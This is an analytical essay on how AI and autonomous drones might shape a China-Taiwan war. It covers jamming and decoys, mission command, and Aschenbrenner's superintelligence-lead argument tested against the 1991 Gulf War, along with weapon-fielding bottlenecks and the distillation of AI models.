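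These ideas suit land war better than a sea crossing. Landing ships can also leave from different ports, but they have no cover at sea and must eventually approach a few suitable beaches or ports. Robotic mass therefore probably helps Taiwan during the crossing. After a successful landing, however, Chinese troops could dig in and use drones to defend the beachhead, and Taiwan's army would have to attack across open ground to dislodge them. The advantage can shift from Taiwan to China within a day or two, which makes the hours around the landing especially important.

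More sceptical analysts think this exaggerates the effect of drones. Mandle (2026) regards them as one step in a longer information revolution that has not made conventional forces obsolete, but accepts that full autonomy might. Whether commanders would allow full autonomy depends partly on how they divide decisions between headquarters, local units and machines.

### Who makes the decisions

RAND expects command to change the least of the competitions. Under mission command, a headquarters might order a drone unit to stop ships from reaching a certain port before dawn but let the unit choose its targets and routes.

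According to ScienceBlog, RAND rejects the forecasts that AI would end this arrangement, either by letting one machine direct the whole war from one place or by making each swarm clever enough to need no headquarters. RAND argues that the scarce resource is information, not thinking power. AI would make both headquarters and local units more capable, but neither would have all the information the other has.

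For example, a unit on the coast may see that half the approaching barges are riding high in the water and so are probably empty. Headquarters may know that another fleet has sailed and that no more missiles will arrive for a week. Neither can make a good decision without the other's information, which a faster computer in either place wouldn't provide.

In *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) treat this unequal information as a foundation of mission command, not a defect. They propose using AI to condense field reports on their way up the chain of command and to turn decisions into short guidance on the way down.

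The case for more central control is that links between units could carry far more information than people can read, and an AI at headquarters could use all of it. It could also avoid sending several drones at the same boat. If 100 drones each choose one of 100 boats at random, they attack only about 63 different boats, but a central planner could send one drone to each.

The planner is useless to drones that can't receive its instructions. If links work half the time, drones that depend on headquarters attack 50 boats on average, and independent drones attack 63. Drones that follow the central plan when they can and otherwise choose for themselves attack about 82. Central control alone beats independence only if links work more than 63% of the time, but combining the two is at least as good as either alone at any level of jamming. Mission command also combines the two, which is a good reason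 to expect it to survive.

Central planning is improving quickly, though. In a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, and 97% of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of theirs were viable. Richards and Arrington (2026) note in *The Machine Staff* that a company had cleaned up the data beforehand and that the test lasted only two weeks. An operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. In June 2026 the Pentagon introduced Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, while people still select the targets.

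AI could help headquarters hide. Richards and Arrington expect it to allow smaller staffs that spread out more easily and send fewer radio signals. But a small staff has fewer people to take over if a link fails or an officer is killed. Richards and Arrington recommend cutting the staff who produce information and largely keeping those who coordinate it and answer for the results.

Leaders also centralise decisions for political reasons. A president who fears nuclear escalation may insist on approving attacks near the Chinese mainland, even if this is less efficient. CNAS (2021) argued that American forces should learn to fight with degraded networks because China's highly centralised command would cope less well with them. AI might reduce that weakness, because Chinese leaders who don't trust junior officers to improvise may be more willing to trust software that carries their own instructions.

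### How jamming makes decoys more useful

The competitions affect each other most strongly when one side responds to the other's countermeasures. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024) describes how both armies in Ukraine jam communications between drones and their operators. This jamming gives each army a reason to let its drones finish an attack without an operator. The Belfer Center expects China's defences to limit semi-autonomous drones and make fully autonomous ones more urgent. But a drone that attacks without an operator must also recognise its target without one, which gives the enemy a reason to build decoys.

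Suppose a defender sends 100 drones against 20 landing ships, and half of the drones hit whatever they aim at. If the drones need operators and jamming cuts nine links out of ten, they score only five hits. Autonomous drones score 50 despite the jamming. The invader then adds 60 decoy barges. Operators with a working video link can recognise all the decoys, but the drones' software can't recognise any. The table shows the average number of hits on real ships by autonomous drones that operators can also help.

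| | No decoys | Three decoys per ship |
|---|---|---|
| Links working | 50 | 50 |
| Nine links in ten jammed | 50 | 16 |

Used alone, neither jamming nor decoys prevent any of these drones' hits, but together they prevent about two thirds of them. An analyst who studied only one would wrongly conclude that the invader was wasting its money on it.

Autonomy still helps the defender, since 16 hits are better than five. Even against nine decoys per ship, the drones would average between nine and ten hits. Real operators and software would fall between these extremes, but the pattern holds as long as people with a working link recognise decoys better than the drones do.

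Armies are already preparing for this kind of contest. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed systems in the U.S. Army's new concept of operations. At sea, a small boat with metal reflectors can look like a much larger ship on radar, though a camera would show the difference in daylight. Civilian ships would add to the confusion, because China has practised moving troops on ferries, and an autonomous drone might be unable to tell a ferry full of soldiers from one full of passengers.

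The defender would next let the drones compare what they see. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer 20 km away needs about 400 times as much power as a drone 1 km away to be equally strong at the receiver. Links between neighbouring drones may therefore still work when the link to headquarters has failed. A drone with a camera could warn the rest that a large radar echo comes from a small boat.

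Jamming also gives away the jammer's position. Several receivers can easily locate a ship that broadcasts noise across the Strait, and a drone can home in on the signal. The invader could put jammers on its decoys too, but then each decoy would cost more and the invader could afford fewer of them.

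## When one side is years ahead: the 1991 Gulf War as an analogy for a lead in AI

Decoy barges protect an invasion fleet only if the defender's drones can't recognise them. A defender whose AI was years ahead might recognise every one and build decoys that the invader could never detect. The RAND framework leaves out such cases because it assumes that both sides have advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks one side could develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, well before the other. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

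### The argument in four steps

Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to open a similar gap much faster, in what amounts to four steps:

1. *Research.* Billions of automated scientists and engineers work day and night, and make a century of military progress in less than a decade.
2. *Weapons.* Their discoveries lead to drone swarms, sensors that can find submarines, far better missile defences and weapons that nobody has yet imagined.
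3. *Production.* Robots take over human labour and build more robot factories, which turn out millions of interceptors and billions of drones.
4. *Use.* The leader uses these weapons, or threatens to, before its rival has anything similar.

A simple calculation shows what the first step requires. Suppose the leader's technology advances *m* times as fast as usual during the *L* years before its rival gets the same AI, while the rival's advances at the usual speed. The gap at the end, measured in years of ordinary progress, is:

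gap = (m − 1) × L

A century of progress in a decade means that m is 10. A lead of two years then produces a gap of 18 years, and a lead of three years produces 27, which is close to the gap Aschenbrenner sees in the 1991 Gulf War. If m is only 3, a three-year lead produces a gap of six years.

But this gap is in knowledge, whereas Iraq lost to weapons that the coalition had already built, tested and trained with. The analogy therefore also depends on how quickly the leader in AI can build, test and train with new weapons. Aschenbrenner accepts that "many frictions" could slow this down, but he thinks the leader could win without any godlike advances.

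### The losses of 1991

Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts the dead at 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000, almost 100 for each coalition tank.

Biddle (*Victory Misunderstood*, 1996) counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops. Higher counts probably include accidental deaths. By his count, the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. Even the most accurate published forecast of coalition losses was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

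About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the six weeks of bombing, though many people credited air power with winning the war. Biddle estimates that at least 600 of them fought back, more tanks than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Press, in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, concludes that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory.

Better tanks don't explain the result either. The US Marines attacked in M60 tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the heat-detecting sights, larger guns and improved armour of the Army's tanks, and they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newest tanks usually lost mock battles to a well-drilled practice enemy with vehicles simulating the Soviet T-72, which the Iraqis also used.

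### What the Iraqis did wrong

Biddle argues that the coalition suffered so few losses because its technology let it exploit Iraqi mistakes. His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, when an American cavalry regiment met a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire.

The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. American shells went straight through the sand, and the piles showed where the tanks were. Iraqi lookouts sent no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, tank crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so many of the tanks were probably empty when the Americans opened fire.

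Analysts from the US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses later simulated the battle on a computer, changing a few conditions at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Change from the real battle | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis receive a warning | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqis dig in and receive a warning | almost 50 |
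| Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and Iraqis receive a warning | 39 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out instead of together | more than 25 |

With both mistakes corrected, the Iraqis lost about 30 vehicles instead of 86. The number of Iraqi vehicles lost for each American one fell from 43 to 0.6, with American technology unchanged. A dug-in crew stays below ground until it sees a target, so thermal sights have nothing to detect at long range. Correcting only one mistake hardly helped, because the Americans could still exploit the other.

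Biddle acknowledges that a simulation of one battle can't prove a general rule, but other evidence from the war fits his argument. The same coalition technology failed against Scud crews who hid well. China's armed forces seem to have learned a different lesson. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military documents mention better personnel but focus on making the services fight together.

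### Could skill protect the side that is behind?

Iraq's mistakes were elementary, and a major power would be unlikely to make all of them. AI could also make up for some of a defender's lack of skill. Even a language model several years behind the best could check a defensive plan for missing lookouts. A modest lead in AI might therefore achieve less against China than thermal sights did against Iraq.

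A very large lead might be different. Superintelligent software could exploit mistakes too subtle for any human opponent to notice, much as chess programs do. It might also help produce weapons that defeat the usual precautions. For example, digging in protects a tank from another tank's gun but not from a drone that dives from above. The simulations can't show the effect of such a lead, because they compare armies with and without equipment that already existed in 1991.

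### From design to delivery

Research is often a small part of the time it takes to field a weapon. Steckler gives the example of the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. The US Navy awarded the contract in 2012 and the aircraft flew a year later, but it wasn't cleared for operations until 2019. If AI had produced a finished design overnight, the Navy would have saved at most one of those seven years, unless AI's design also needed less testing.

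The THAAD missile-defence system was first fielded in 2008, 16 years after its contract in 1992. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused years of failed tests. AI could help more in a case like this by finding faults before the first launch.

Building factories would also take time. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. If the leader's economy grew by 30% a year and its rival's by 3%, the leader's economy would double relative to its rival's in three years and grow tenfold relative to it in ten. A lead of one to three years would therefore be too short for the leader to overwhelm its rival through production, unless robot factories multiplied much faster than 30% a year.

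Slow fielding doesn't refute the argument by itself, though, because the rival has to build and test its weapons too:

head start in the field = lead in AI + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

| Lead in AI | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Head start in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | 6 years | 7 years |
| 2 years | 6 years | 3 years | none: the rival is a year ahead |
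| 3 months | 6 years | 6 years | 3 months |

If both sides take equally long to field new technology, the leader's advantage starts later but lasts just as long, although the rival also has more time to copy the AI or the weapons. If the rival fields what it invents or copies quickly enough, the leader loses its advantage altogether, which is what Horowitz worries about in the case of the United States and China.

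### Replicator: thousands planned, hundreds delivered

The Pentagon's Replicator programme shows that fielding can be slow even when the weapon already exists. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023. By the deadline two years later, it had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands, according to current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025).

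Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that, according to Steckler, cost about $100,000 each, far more than Ukraine's FPV drones. The Switchblade was already in production, and Ukraine had used it with poor results because early testing hadn't prepared it for Russian jamming.

Two officials involved in Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause of the shortfall. Hicks had hoped to move faster by not setting up a separate budget, so the money came through the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones, and two offices managed the Switchblade purchase, one for the aircraft and one for the munition.

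A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Responsible Statecraft, found that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were unfinished or only concepts. The Pentagon also had trouble finding software that could command large numbers of different drones.

T. S. Allen, who directed this phase of the programme, defends its record. Aviation Today (2025) reported that he told a panel thousands more drones were on contract and still being built when he left, and that he called the result "sort of, mission accomplished". Supporters quoted by The Washington Times (2025) say the programme's more important achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys new systems. The exact number delivered is secret. The Washington Times reports that a new group under Special Operations Command has since taken over the programme. The Royal Australian Air Force's *'It's alive'* describes the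 group as concentrating on larger attack drones.

Better AI might have supplied the missing control software and picked out the systems that weren't ready. It couldn't have merged the two purchasing offices or changed the services' contracts, because only officials had that authority.

### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, groups the causes of such delays into eight bottlenecks and considers what would happen to them in a total war with a country like China.

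| Bottleneck | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Image recognition is about 30% worse on computers small enough for a drone | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with an outdated drone until 2025 | Weakens after early setbacks |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed one Switchblade purchase | Speed up quickly |
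| Political obstacles | Congress kept the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Among the first to disappear |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers rely on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Remain in part |
| Testing | The Fire Scout needed six years after its first flight | Speeds up, but weapons must still be safe enough to use |
| Integration | Replicator's drones came without new doctrine | Remains difficult |
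| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Remains while people are responsible for the use of force |

AI could help with several of these. It could compress image-recognition software to fit on a drone, run more tests in simulation and draft a training course. But people take longer to trust a new system. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship was unsure about using an AI-based software update in combat, and so postponed it.

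Training also takes time. Ukrainian soldiers told researchers that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. In May 2023 the United States agreed to let Ukraine have F-16s, and the first arrived in August 2024. The jets took several more months to have much effect, and some crashed in that time, although the F-16 had been in service for more than 40 years. Autonomous weapons would need fewer pilots, but they would still need mechanics, planners and commanders who know what the weapons can do.

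Simple weapons can arrive much faster. SpektreWorks, a company that may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build the LUCAS attack drone, which was flying in combat less than a year later. LUCAS also shows how quickly a follower can catch up, since its designers needed only an enemy's drone, the Iranian Shahed, to copy.

Steckler studied only one country, mostly in peacetime. A government that believed superintelligence would decide its survival might remove many of these obstacles before a war. China also faces different obstacles. Analysts at JPMorganChase describe the United States as betting on the most capable AI, and China as betting on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems. If both countries are right about their strengths, the United States would lead in AI, but China would take less time to field it.

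### How long a lead in AI lasts

On Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) attributes much of this to *distillation*, training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers. Developers don't need access to the stronger model's code, and imitation is much cheaper than discovering the same patterns from raw data.

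Elbaum cites a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers taught a model to follow instructions for about $600. That figure leaves out most of the work, because they started with a model that Meta had already trained, but it shows how little the final stage of catching up can cost. Schneider compares distillation with the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union took about three years to match. He thinks a country could catch up with a model in about three months if it can distil it.

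By the formula above, if AI makes research ten times as fast, a three-month lead produces a gap of just over two years. For the same lead to produce a 20-year gap, AI would have to make research 81 times as fast. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI improved itself quickly enough, but that requires research to be much faster than his century of progress in a decade.

The Arena figure probably understates the American lead. Votes on ordinary conversations are a poor measure of a model's ability to do weapons research, and companies don't release all their best models, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos showed. Rivals also can't distil a model whose answers they never see. Elbaum suggests giving the Pentagon exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before their public release, which would delay rivals for a while.

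Theft could end even a secret lead. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the key algorithms, or a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, unless American laboratories become much more secure. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China is first to build AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

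Chip controls matter even after a country steals a model, because it needs computing power to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the country could run a tenth as many automated scientists. If research speed grows with the square root of their number, its research would go about a third as fast. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022, but the gap on Arena has narrowed. Aschenbrenner expected China to get round the restrictions by making large numbers of less efficient chips and building power stations faster than the United States.

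### Turning a lead into victory

In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, Andrew Lohn of CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy centre, describes how better AI could lead to a larger goal. The AI has to be put to use, provide an advantage in a particular contest and help achieve that goal despite what the enemy does. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some contests, but he thinks bottlenecks and countermeasures will limit how many. In many others, the lead may be "too small and fleeting" to decide the outcome. CNAS similarly points out that AI must do a useful job more cheaply than the alternatives, and that sometimes it won't.

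Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, by finding submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. James Fearon, a political scientist, disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that nobody could test such an attack realistically, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from outside networks and other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with far stronger conventional forces still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power.

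Fearon's argument is stronger when the lead is a few years, because the attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time. A much longer lead is harder to judge. Even a false belief that a lead would be decisive could provoke an attack. For this reason, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough that rivals would gain little from attacking it.

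### Which competitions would change most

Cyber conflict would probably change first, because new software needs no factory. Suppose each side runs a program with 300 flaws. The leader's AI finds 270 flaws in each program, the rival's AI finds 30 in each, and each side patches the flaws it finds in its own. By the earlier formula, the leader can use an average of 243 flaws against its rival, and the rival can use only three against the leader. If both sides found 270, each could use 27. A large lead therefore helps the leader both attack and defend, so it matters much less whether AI favours attack or defence. The leader would still have to reach computers that aren't connected to the internet.

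Hiding and finding would change next. In the earlier example of one launcher and nine decoys, the leader might need only 1.1 weapons for each launcher it destroyed, while its rival needed nine. But the leader would still need enough satellites and drones to collect the data.

Mass and capability would probably change last, because the leader would have to build new weapons, but the change could be very large. RAND's ceiling of nine for relative lethality applies only to opponents of similar standing. If the square law held at 73 Easting, each American vehicle was about 95 times as lethal as an Iraqi one, or about 48 times counting a second American vehicle, lost to friendly fire. Iraq would then have needed seven to ten times as many vehicles as the Americans to win. Some of the difference in lethality came from skill, but it shows that numbers can't always make up for a large gap in quality.

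### What would show that AI is shortening the path

The clearest gains so far are in software. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, said that image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. These gains let commanders use existing weapons faster rather than giving them new ones.

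Schneider said he would be convinced by breakthroughs in materials that engineers could put into weapons. An AI-invented coating on an aircraft in regular service would be much better evidence than a laboratory result. The time from contract to operational use would also have to fall for complex weapons with new designs. The Fire Scout took seven years and THAAD took 16, which gives a rough basis for comparison. The LUCAS isn't comparable because its designers copied an existing drone.

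Cutting design to a month would still not produce new weapons quickly if testing took six years. Aschenbrenner's case would be much stronger if a military used AI to design a new missile, got it through realistic tests within a year and had thousands in service the year after. A rival with older AI would then have to match that arsenal within the same two years.
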